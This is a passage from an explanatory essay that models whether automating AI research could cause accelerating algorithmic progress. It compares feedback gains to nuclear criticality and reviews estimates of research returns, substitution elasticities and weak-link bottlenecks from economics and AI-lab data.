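Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a sum. Past progress affects the rate of improvement directly, with elasticity φ, and indirectly through AI. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises effort by s per cent, the indirect effect is λs. Progress accelerates if the total elasticity, φ + λs, exceeds 1. If φ is below 1, subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives G > 1. The total elasticity and G therefore reach 1 together but otherwise differ. The following table uses a λ of 1 and a φ of 0.2.

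| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total elasticity, φ + λs | 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Feedback gain, G = r × s | 0.625 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth with outside inputs fixed | slows | stays constant | accelerates |

The return to research is above 1 in all three columns, but growth accelerates only in the last. A high return does not make growth accelerate if better algorithms add little to research effort.

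Published figures are hard to compare because authors use the letter r for different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the total elasticity. Davidson and Houlden's r also accounts for the limit that a fixed supply of computers for experiments places on research, so it corresponds to G. Each quantity has a threshold at 1 in the model that uses it, but a value of 1.2 for one does not imply 1.2 for another.

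Even a correct value of G describes only the present. The elasticities can change as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" in which G exceeds 1 for a while and then falls back. Their own rough calculation puts the gain below 1 at present, though rising. Algorithmic efficiency could also accelerate without a matching acceleration in what AI can do, if each further gain in efficiency added less and less capability. When several industries improve one another's technology, the condition applies to their combined feedback, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

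### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev reaches the same threshold by asking whether a small improvement in AI grows or fades over successive rounds of development. To measure capability, x, the model averages the logarithms of how much cheaper each task in a fixed set of research tasks has become. Halving the cost of every task therefore adds about 0.69 to x, however cheap the tasks already are.

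Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is the realised gain from a small rise in x divided by the accompanying increase in difficulty. The realised gain is the percentage increase in research productivity, minus whatever is lost in testing and building the next system. The increase in difficulty is how much less a given amount of research achieves as x rises. Improvements build on one another if the reproduction number is above 1.

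With constant elasticities, this number equals r. Let x be the natural logarithm of A, so that the rate of change of x is the percentage growth rate of A. If AI does all the research and effort is proportional to A, the Jones equation becomes:

rate of change of x = constant × e^(λx) × e^(−(1−φ)x)

The factor e^(λx) represents the feedback, so the realised gain is λ. The factor e^(−(1−φ)x) represents difficulty, which rises at the rate 1 − φ. Burtsev's number is therefore λ/(1 − φ), which equals r. If effort rises by s per cent for each 1 per cent rise in A, the realised gain is λs and Burtsev's number equals G.

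The constant in this equation, which includes the amount of computing hardware, has no effect on the ratio. A laboratory that doubles its hardware will do research faster without moving closer to the threshold. This is why Burtsev argues that rapid progress alone cannot show that AI research is supercritical. Under the equations, a well-funded laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.7 can advance faster, for a time, than a poorly funded one with 1.3.

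### Why algorithms do not behave like neutrons

The chain reaction in a pile dies out if k is below 1 and nothing else supplies neutrons, but AI progress only slows if G is below 1 and outside inputs are fixed. This is because a neutron disappears when a nucleus absorbs it, so each generation must replace the last, while an algorithm remains in use after it has helped to produce a better one. Research therefore adds to what already exists, and A keeps rising as long as people or AI systems continue to do research.

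| Value of k or G | Neutrons in a pile with no source | Algorithmic efficiency with outside inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fall towards zero | Rises, but each doubling takes longer |
| Exactly 1 | Stay constant | Doubles at equal intervals |
| Above 1 | Double at equal intervals | Rises, and each doubling takes less time |

The neutron population is therefore a poor match for A and a better match for its growth rate. The population and the growth rate both fall when the number is below 1, stay constant when it is 1, and rise when it is above 1. A reader who matches neutrons with capability will expect too little progress in all three rows.

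Progress below the threshold can still become very slow. At an r of 0.7, the first ten doublings in the earlier example take about 53 years, and the next ten would take more than a thousand. Yudkowsky's 2008 phrase "flat or FOOM" comes close to describing the later period, but not the earlier one, in which algorithms become a thousand times as efficient within a human lifetime.

Above the threshold, a pile with a constant k grows exponentially, whereas AI in this model grows faster than any exponential. When r is 1.3, infinitely many doublings occur within about 6.8 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this cannot happen if each round of feedback takes some minimum time, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

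Human population grew in a similar way. According to Forethought, it took about 140 years to double from 800 million in 1760, then 60 years to double again and 40 years to double once more. More people could grow more food and also think of better ways to grow it. A projection based on the growth rate of the 1800s would have badly underestimated the population of 2000. Population growth has since slowed, so projecting further acceleration would also have been a mistake.

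A small lead in capability, measured as a percentage or on a logarithmic scale, does multiply from round to round of AI research as neutrons do. Suppose two identical laboratories have AI do all their research, and a lucky discovery makes one of them 1 per cent more efficient than the other. The other laboratory has easier problems left to solve, so it gradually closes the original gap. Meanwhile, the leader has 1 per cent more research effort, which eventually makes its algorithms about r per cent better than they would otherwise have been.

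Burtsev finds that one laboratory's lead over another is multiplied by r in every development cycle when research is fast compared with the length of the cycle. A 1 per cent lead shrinks to 0.7, 0.49 and then 0.34 per cent if r is 0.7, and grows to 1.3, 1.69 and then 2.2 per cent if r is 1.3. When research is slower, each cycle ends before the extra effort has had its full effect, so the lead changes by less. Both laboratories keep improving whether the gap closes or widens, so "subcritical" in Burtsev's sense means only that the benefit of a lucky discovery fades.

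### Steady growth below the threshold

The comparison with a pile is more useful when outside inputs keep growing, as they have throughout the history of AI. In a subcritical pile, a source of S neutrons per generation maintains a population of S/(1 − k). A similar formula applies to AI research, with the growth rate of A in place of the neutron population.

Let g be the growth rate of A, and suppose that new researchers and computers raise research effort by n per cent a year. Better AI adds a further s per cent for every 1 per cent rise in A, so effort grows at n + sg in total. When growth is steady, A grows r times as fast as effort:

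g = r × (n + sg) = rn + Gg

Solving for g gives g = rn/(1 − G). Without feedback, s would be zero and A would grow at rn, so feedback multiplies the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − G).

The formula can be explained the same way as in the pile. Growth from outside inputs improves AI, which adds G times as much growth. That added growth improves AI further, which adds G² times the original amount, and so on. The sum 1 + G + G² + … equals 1/(1 − G) when G is below 1. When G is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and no steady growth rate exists.

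For example, suppose that outside inputs alone double research effort every year and that r is 0.8. Without feedback, A would double 0.8 times a year. If a 1 per cent gain in A adds 0.5 per cent to effort, G is 0.4 and A doubles 1.33 times a year. If it adds 1 per cent, G is 0.8 and A doubles four times a year. That is five times as fast as without feedback, but growth still depends entirely on outside inputs. If these stopped growing, progress would gradually slow, much as the neutron population in a subcritical pile falls when someone removes the source.

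The result assumes that r and s stay constant while AI improves, and that outside inputs grow at a steady rate that does not depend on AI. The second assumption fails for a company that spends its growing income from AI on more computers. The result also assumes that AI multiplies the work of people and machines, for example by making every researcher 10 per cent more productive however many there are, and that growth has had time to settle at its new rate.

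That last requirement shows a difference from the pile. The next table shows how long growth takes to reach 90 per cent of its final rate if feedback begins at full strength. It assumes that λ is 1, outside inputs double effort every year and feedback acts without delay.

| k or G | Multiple, 1/(1 − k) or 1/(1 − G) | Pile: generations to reach 90% | AI research: years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
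| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 | 9.8 |

Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the wait ten times as long in the pile but adds only three and a half years in AI research. Faster growth in A brings the next increase in growth sooner, whereas neutron generations stay the same length. Real delays in building and testing AI systems would lengthen these times, especially in the last row.

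If G rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the steady growth rate would double, and progress would accelerate for several years as growth approached the new rate. An observer might easily mistake this kind of adjustment for an explosion. Tadepalli's definition of an intelligence explosion excludes such cases, because outside inputs are still growing and the growth rate eventually settles.

Under this formula, the steady growth rate can also increase substantially while G stays below 1. It doubles when G rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and doubles again when G rises from 0.9 to 0.95. A government worried about the speed of AI progress would have good reason to care about such changes even if it were certain that G would never reach 1.

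### Good's argument and full automation

Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines. In the Jones equation, complete automation on fixed hardware makes research effort proportional to A, so s equals 1 and G equals r. Automation doesn't make undiscovered ideas easier to find or stop parallel researchers from duplicating work. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though every machine designs a better successor.

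Progress that keeps slowing might still be very fast at first. Davidson and Houlden distinguish the initial speed-up from automation, for which their median guess is a factor of eight, from any acceleration that follows. Suppose that human researchers were doubling A every year and that automation cuts the time for the next doubling to a month and a half. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, each later doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the eighth takes a full year. When the eighth begins, about two and a half years have passed and algorithms are 128 times as efficient, compared with about six times at the old pace. Although progress slowed throughout those years, the people living through them might well call them an explosion.

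A defender of Good could reply that better algorithms can make each AI researcher more intelligent, as well as letting a laboratory run more copies of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point, describing the simple model as a "labour explosion" and suggesting that it may be a lower bound. If a 1 per cent gain in A raised effective research effort by more than 1 per cent, G would be larger than r. With an r of 0.7, progress would accelerate if the increase in effort exceeded about 1.43 per cent. This is a serious reply, but it depends on how much extra intelligence contributes to research, which Good's argument does not establish.

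An explosion does not require full automation either. In Tadepalli's model, people always remain essential for some research tasks, but the share of these tasks shrinks as AI improves. Growth can accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough at the tasks it has taken over.

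## How rising research difficulty changes the gain

The feedback gain, G, stays constant as AI improves only if the return to research, r, and the response of research effort to better algorithms both stay constant, or if changes in the two happen to offset each other. The return to research probably doesn't stay constant, because research in most fields gets harder over time.

Rising difficulty lowers r, however, only if later doublings of algorithmic efficiency, at constant effort, cut the growth rate by a larger percentage than earlier ones did. In the Jones equation with λ at 1 and φ at 0.2, every doubling cuts it by the same 43 per cent, so r stays at 1.25. If a doubling eventually cut the growth rate by 50 per cent, r would be 1, and at 75 per cent it would be 0.5. Anyone who predicts that rising difficulty will end a period of acceleration therefore has to show that difficulty rises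 at an increasing rate.

### Why ideas get harder to find

People usually try the easiest and most promising ideas first, and some kinds of improvement have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50 per cent efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. Better tools can offset both effects, so data are needed to tell whether research gets harder overall.

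The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), whose second author is the Charles Jones of the Jones equation. The paper treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher contributes. Across the industries, products and firms it covers, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Its leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

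r for chips is high, so the 18-fold increase in research effort is compatible with self-sustaining growth. That increase is a little over four doublings. If density doubled every two years for about forty years, it doubled about twenty times, which puts r at nearly 5.

For the American economy as a whole, r is far below 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. The ratio of the two is 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated. Ideas also became harder to find in the previous case, even though r was far above 1 there.

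Erdil and colleagues also doubt that the economy-wide data can support a precise estimate of r. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the wages of highly educated men. That count and productivity both rose so smoothly that the 66 yearly observations are about as useful as three for separating the effect of research effort from that of past progress. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the fits implied that more research slows progress. They also could not statistically rule out that the counted researchers had no effect. Research may still be useful, but trusting an r of 0.32 requires some other reason to believe that those researchers drove productivity.

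### Estimates of r for software

Software gives a closer comparison with AI, and the best data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. They converted its playing strength into efficiency, treating a gain of about 99 rating points as equivalent to halving the computing power needed for the same standard of play. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

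The 255 observations of efficiency made it possible to estimate λ and φ separately. The estimate of r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is below 1 but does not exclude 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55 per cent a year, by that of testing, 23 per cent, gives 2.4. This is too high because efficiency would have kept rising for a while even if testing had not increased, and the ratio counts that rise as a result of extra effort.

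For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of progress and measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. They started with a range of possible values for r from 0.03 to 37.5 and used each observation to narrow it.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
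| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges include values below 1. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the model is correct and that authors are the right thing to count. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough because it combines a published remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Causation may also run the other way, since a field that looks promising attracts researchers.

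A single average for each field also cannot show whether r changed during the period. The estimates are therefore some evidence of how large r was, but almost none of whether it stays constant.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the history of software in their 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper's estimates and those of Erdil and colleagues both indicate that past discoveries alone do not make progress accelerate. Any acceleration therefore has to come from AI's contribution to research effort.

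In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated r for AI at about 1. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, the staff of leading laboratories and the computing power for experiments each triple every year. The result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. The table applies the other estimates they list, with effort still tripling each year.

| Estimate of yearly algorithmic progress | Growth in efficiency | Implied r |
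|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Initial training, the figure they use | 3 times | 1.00 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.10 |

The growth in research effort is also uncertain. If effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6. The calculation also divides one growth rate by another, a method that, for chess, gave a value nearly three times too high. Some of the progress attributed to research may also have come from growing computing power. An r of about 1 is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence is too weak to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

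### A limit on what research can find

Burtsev works out what happens if difficulty does rise at an increasing rate. His model gives each broad approach to AI research a limit, X, on the capability it can reach. Direct research productivity, meaning the productivity of research before any help from better AI, falls as capability, x, nears the limit:

direct research productivity = (1 − x/X)^β

In his examples, X is 1, today's capability is 0 and β is 2. At a capability of 0.5, direct productivity is a quarter of its present level, and at 0.8 it is a twenty-fifth.

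The rate at which research gets harder is β/(X − x). It rises from 2 today to 4 at a capability of 0.5 and 10 at 0.8, and grows without bound as x approaches X. In the Jones equation, the corresponding rate, 1 − φ, is constant.

Feedback works against this difficulty. Burtsev assumes that a potential gain, a, measures how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing were lost along the way. Only half of it survives testing and development at first, but the share rises to 88 per cent at a capability of 0.2 and 99 per cent at 0.5. The recursive reproduction number, which must exceed 1 for small improvements to build on one another, is then:

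reproduction number = a × surviving share × (1 − x)/2

When *a* is 6, the number starts at 1.5 and rises to about 2.1 as developers lose less of each gain. It then falls to 1.5 at a capability of 0.5 and to 0.6 at a capability of 0.8. As long as feedback stays finite, the number must drop below 1 before the limit.

Burtsev sets artificial general intelligence, or broad competence at important tasks, at a capability of 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He runs the model with four feedback strengths and a half-year delay before each improvement benefits research. The last two columns give his results, and the peaks and crossing points follow from the formula above.

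| Potential gain, a | Peak reproduction number | Capability at which it falls below 1 | Years to reach 0.5 | Years from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | Never above 1 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | Never above 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

All three supercritical cases eventually fall back below the threshold, but the timing matters more. With a = 15, the reproduction number is still 1.5 when AI reaches the higher level, so rising difficulty does not prevent a transition of less than six months. It would eventually end the acceleration, but too late to give people the time to react that some had hoped for.

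When a is 3, the reproduction number falls below 1 before AI reaches the lower level, so the whole 11.8-year interval is subcritical. The interval is still about a sixth as long as it would be without feedback, because earlier improvements continue to help. During those years, AI's contribution makes research between three and a half and nine times as productive as it would otherwise be.

The scenarios show how feedback and difficulty interact, but Burtsev states that they are not forecasts. No direct measurements constrain the potential gain, the value of β or the share of each gain that survives, and he chose them to produce different kinds of behaviour. The numbers of years are meaningful only given his choices. He set the 24 years to match expert surveys that put artificial general intelligence at around 2050. The 72 years depend heavily on how close he placed the higher level to the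 limit. If he had placed it at 0.6, the interval without feedback would have been 12 years.

### Low-hanging apples

A single measure of capability treats all remaining improvements as equally available to people and machines. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, where a person can reach every apple and an AI agent only those below a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then:

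apples left = h × e^−(human picking + agent picking) + (1 − h) × e^−(human picking)

Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and picks half of those still within reach each month, while a person picks 10 per cent of everything left on the tree. After one month of working alone, the agent leaves 80 per cent of the apples and the person leaves 90 per cent. The person overtakes the agent in the fifth month, leaving 59 per cent to the agent's 61. After a year, the person has left 28 per cent, while the agent has left 60 per cent because it can't reach those apples.

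A second AI agent of the same kind would make the easier discoveries faster and then stop at the same level of difficulty. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation of AI to bring a one-time jump in progress, after which human research continues at its old percentage rate. In models such as Eth and Davidson's, by contrast, AI already matches human researchers, so cheaper AI enlarges the research workforce and the faster pace lasts.

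One of Cunningham and Shetty's examples is an experiment that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026. An agent spent about two days trying some 700 changes to the training of a small language model. It found about 20 that worked together, and they cut training time by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that such contributions are worth between a week and a month of a professional's work. That estimate applies to the AI of early 2026, and their model implies that later systems will make harder discoveries.

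Progress can sustain itself in this model if picking apples makes the next agent taller. Suppose every two new apples make the next agent one centimetre taller. If each extra centimetre brings three more apples within reach, it makes the next agent 1.5 centimetres taller, and growth speeds up. If it brings only one more, the next agent gains half a centimetre, and progress dwindles. For progress to sustain itself, improvements must lie densely enough just above the agent's present reach. Their density may vary with height, so the gain could fall below 1 where apples are sparse and rise above 1 again higher up. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as a proof of concept and have not measured the density of real improvements.

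The apple-picking model also gives reason to doubt predictions about AI based on past values of r. Those values come mostly from human research, and Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that all research inputs draw on existing knowledge in the same way. In the model, a given percentage increase in human effort continues to have the same effect on progress, while the same increase in agent effort has a shrinking effect. An r of 1 estimated from human research could therefore overstate the return to agents. The error would shrink as agents became able to make the same kinds of discovery as people.

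### Reactors, limits and new approaches

A falling gain makes AI research more like a working reactor and less like the simplest pile of uranium. A reactor's k drops when the fuel heats up, and it also declines over months as the reactor consumes its uranium-235 and fission leaves behind fragments that absorb neutrons. Operators therefore start with more fuel than the reactor needs and hold k down with absorbing materials. They reduce the absorption as the fuel weakens, and eventually replace some of the fuel.

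Rising research difficulty is more like the depletion of a reactor's fuel than the heating of it. Fuel gets hotter as the reactor's power rises, which slows a reaction that is growing too fast, and the effect fades when the fuel cools. In the models of Jones and Burtsev, difficulty depends on how much researchers have already discovered, not on how quickly they discovered it, so a laboratory that stops work for a year returns to problems that are just as hard. Rising difficulty can therefore end a period of acceleration without keeping the pace manageable while it lasts. The comparison with a pile whose k is fixed fails because the gain changes, but AI research could still be supercritical for long enough to transform the technology.

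How long amplification might last depends on where the limit lies. Capability in Burtsev's model is a logarithm of how much cheaper research tasks have become. Suppose that halving their cost doubles research productivity and that β is 2. The reproduction number then stays above 1 until only about a sevenfold reduction in cost remains. If costs can fall a thousandfold in total, amplification continues until they have fallen about 135-fold; if they can fall a millionfold, until about 135,000-fold. So a defender of fast takeoff can accept that every approach has a limit and still expect an enormous change before the limit matters.

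Past progress gives that reply some support. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is far more than the twofold speedup still possible in a kernel running at half its maximum efficiency. But how much improvement remains can't be inferred from past gains, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it in advance.

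A new research approach can also move the limit, much as fresh fuel raises k in a reactor. In Burtsev's example with a at 3, the reproduction number is about 0.75 when capability reaches 0.5. If a breakthrough then raised the limit from 1 to 1.5, the remaining distance would double and the reproduction number would rise to about 1.5, which would restart the acceleration. Repeated breakthroughs could produce several bursts with slower periods between them. Stockfish had a smaller change of this kind in 2020, when its efficiency jumped after its developers began using a neural network to judge positions.

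Such a restart depends on who can find the new approach. If it takes human insight, the time between bursts depends on the pace of human research. If AI can find new approaches by itself, the feedback moves the limit that was supposed to restrain it, and a model with a fixed X will predict that the acceleration ends sooner than it does.

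## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

The feedback gain, G, depends partly on how much research effort rises as AI improves, and this changes if AI can do only some of the work. Unlike neutrons, research workers are not all interchangeable. For example, a faster programmer can't replace someone who decides which experiment to run.

A system made of unlike parts can still have a threshold. Chicago Pile-1 consisted of lumps of uranium spaced through graphite, and neither material could have sustained a chain reaction by itself. A single value of k still described the whole pile, because the mixture stayed the same while the neutrons multiplied. In AI research, growth changes the mixture, because better algorithms multiply the work that AI does while the amount of human work stays the same. The effect on G then depends on how well AI work can replace human work.

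### When one input runs ahead

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, users raise the ratio of the cheaper input to the dearer one by σ per cent. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. With equal weights, the usual formula for combining two inputs, X and Z, is:

research output = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

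This is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, a family of averages. Suppose AI's work, X, is 100 and human work, Z, is 1. If the two are perfect substitutes, output is their ordinary average, 50.5. If σ is 1, output is the square root of their product, 10. If neither can replace the other at all, output is the smaller of the two, 1. In the table, human work stays at 1 while AI's work increases.

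| AI's work, X | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, is below 1, output has a ceiling however much work AI does. If the two kinds of work have equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times the starting output when σ is 0.5 and 16 times when σ is 0.8, so a modest error in σ can greatly change a forecast. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, puts σ at 0.25 for AI-generated code and human review. At that value, again with equal weights, unlimited code would raise output by only 26 per cent.

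The column for 0.5 also follows Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Suppose a project takes 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of deciding what to test. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours instead of 100, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the decisions would still take 50 hours, so the project could never go more than twice as fast.

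The ceiling matters for G because AI's contribution shrinks well before output reaches the ceiling. At first, making coding 1 per cent faster speeds up the project by about 0.5 per cent, but once coding takes only 5 of the 55 hours, the same improvement adds about 0.09 per cent. Suppose the return to research is 3, which is high, and AI's work grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. G starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when AI's work has doubled, and is below 0.3 when it has grown tenfold. If σ were 1, G would stay at 1.5, and if σ were 2, it would rise towards 3. So with a constant return to research, the gain stays constant, like the k of a simple pile, only if σ is exactly 1.

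### Weak links and the last tasks

Research consists of many tasks, and AI takes them over gradually. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models both ordinary production and the search for new ideas as sets of such tasks, usually with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) below 1. People do each task until someone automates it, then machines do it. Automation also lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. Once machines do half the tasks, twice as many researchers can work on each of the others.

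One round of automation raises research effort once. If laboratories automate a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows by about 11 per cent a year even without new hires, so progress speeds up but does not explode.

Whether growth can explode in their model depends on σ:

- If σ is below 1, machines must take over every task, and past discoveries must also make new ones easier to find.
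- If σ is 1, partial automation can be enough. When output is proportional to the stock of ideas and past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, growth explodes once machines do more than half the tasks in both production and research, provided people keep investing in machines.
- If σ is above 1, growth can explode without any further automation, because machines can make up for a shortage of researchers.

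Full automation may still leave a slow step. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. They connect this to Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Spending shifts towards whatever is still hard to improve. Similarly, coding falls from half the hours to an eleventh in the example above.

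In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that the large gains will come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

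Amdahl's law shows how much the last unautomated tasks can matter. Suppose AI takes over another 10 per cent of the original research work every year and does it instantly.

| Year | Share of work AI does | Speed of research | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | No human limit | |

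In this example, automation proceeds at a constant pace, but research speeds up gradually for years and then very suddenly. This resembles a pile passing its critical point, even though the example contains no feedback. A sudden speed-up in AI research would therefore not prove that G had passed 1. The example also assumes that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first. If they are harder, the sudden speed-up may come much later or never.

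*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds feedback by letting new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research. In the model, with σ set at 0.3, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

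In the slower version, whether people remain essential for a few tasks makes almost no difference to growth for 75 years. Growth records from that period could not show which future was coming, and the same problem arises with a nuclear pile close to its critical point. Jones and Tonetti's measure of total feedback, which has a threshold of 1, is 0.95 in the middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. With population growing at 1 per cent a year, economic growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent. This economy is like a nearly critical pile with a weak neutron source, and weak links make its approach to 19 per cent growth extremely slow.

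These dates depend on how quickly machines take over tasks, and Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each period. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to their views of weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts earlier automation than Jones does, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Historical data cannot settle this disagreement about the pace of automation if AI learns new tasks faster than earlier machines did.

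### Eight times as much code

Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, show how hard it is to measure a weak link. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much finished code to the company's shared codebase per day as in 2024. They warned that this figure "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI.

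Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how much more research each person was doing. His simplest model assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI speeds up only coding, and that people divide their time as productively as possible. If σ between code and other work is 1, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The table applies his formulas to other values of σ.

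| σ | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Research per person | Gain if coding speed doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times | 11% |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times | 41% |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times | 83% |

The estimate of research per person hardly changes. If code and other work are complements, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code, and that speed-up would free many hours for other work. Kwa thought a speed-up of more than 23 times was implausible and concluded that σ is probably above 0.5. His σ compares amounts of finished work when people can move their time between tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the σ in the earlier formula. In his model, research could double even if code and other work could not replace each other at all.

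The last column matters more for takeoff. Three laboratories could all report that AI had nearly tripled their research per person, yet the next doubling of coding speed would add 11 per cent at one and 83 per cent at another. A high multiplier today is therefore weak evidence about G. The share of time that researchers now spend on coding would be better evidence, because it differs greatly between the rows.

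All of this assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of human code. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagreed with Kwa, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The eightfold increase would then really be about 2.7 times, and with σ at 1, research per person would be only 1.6 times as high. That is close to the 1.55 times that Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave as a low-confidence guess before the eightfold figure appeared.

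Kwa replied that code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level after AI was already writing most of it, so wordiness cannot explain much of that rise. His reply is weaker on whether the extra code is useful, since people also write programs they would once have skipped when coding takes less effort. His central estimate was about 2.5 times, but a range from 1.5 to 3 fits the evidence better than any single figure. This range applies to researchers' output, not to the speed of the whole company, which also depends on computing power.

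### Narrow capability and growth spurts

AI laboratories can improve their algorithms without doing many of the tasks that are weak links in the economy. Jones and Tonetti suggest, for example, that people will long be needed to care for a confused patient through the night, rewire a renovated building or run a kindergarten class.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which determines its effect on the economy. Of the two, only narrow capability affects whether algorithmic improvement accelerates. Suppose the total elasticity of algorithmic improvement is 1.2, so improvement accelerates, and every 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes the next one 0.3 per cent less effective at raising broad capability. The corresponding total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so its growth slows even while algorithmic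 improvement accelerates.

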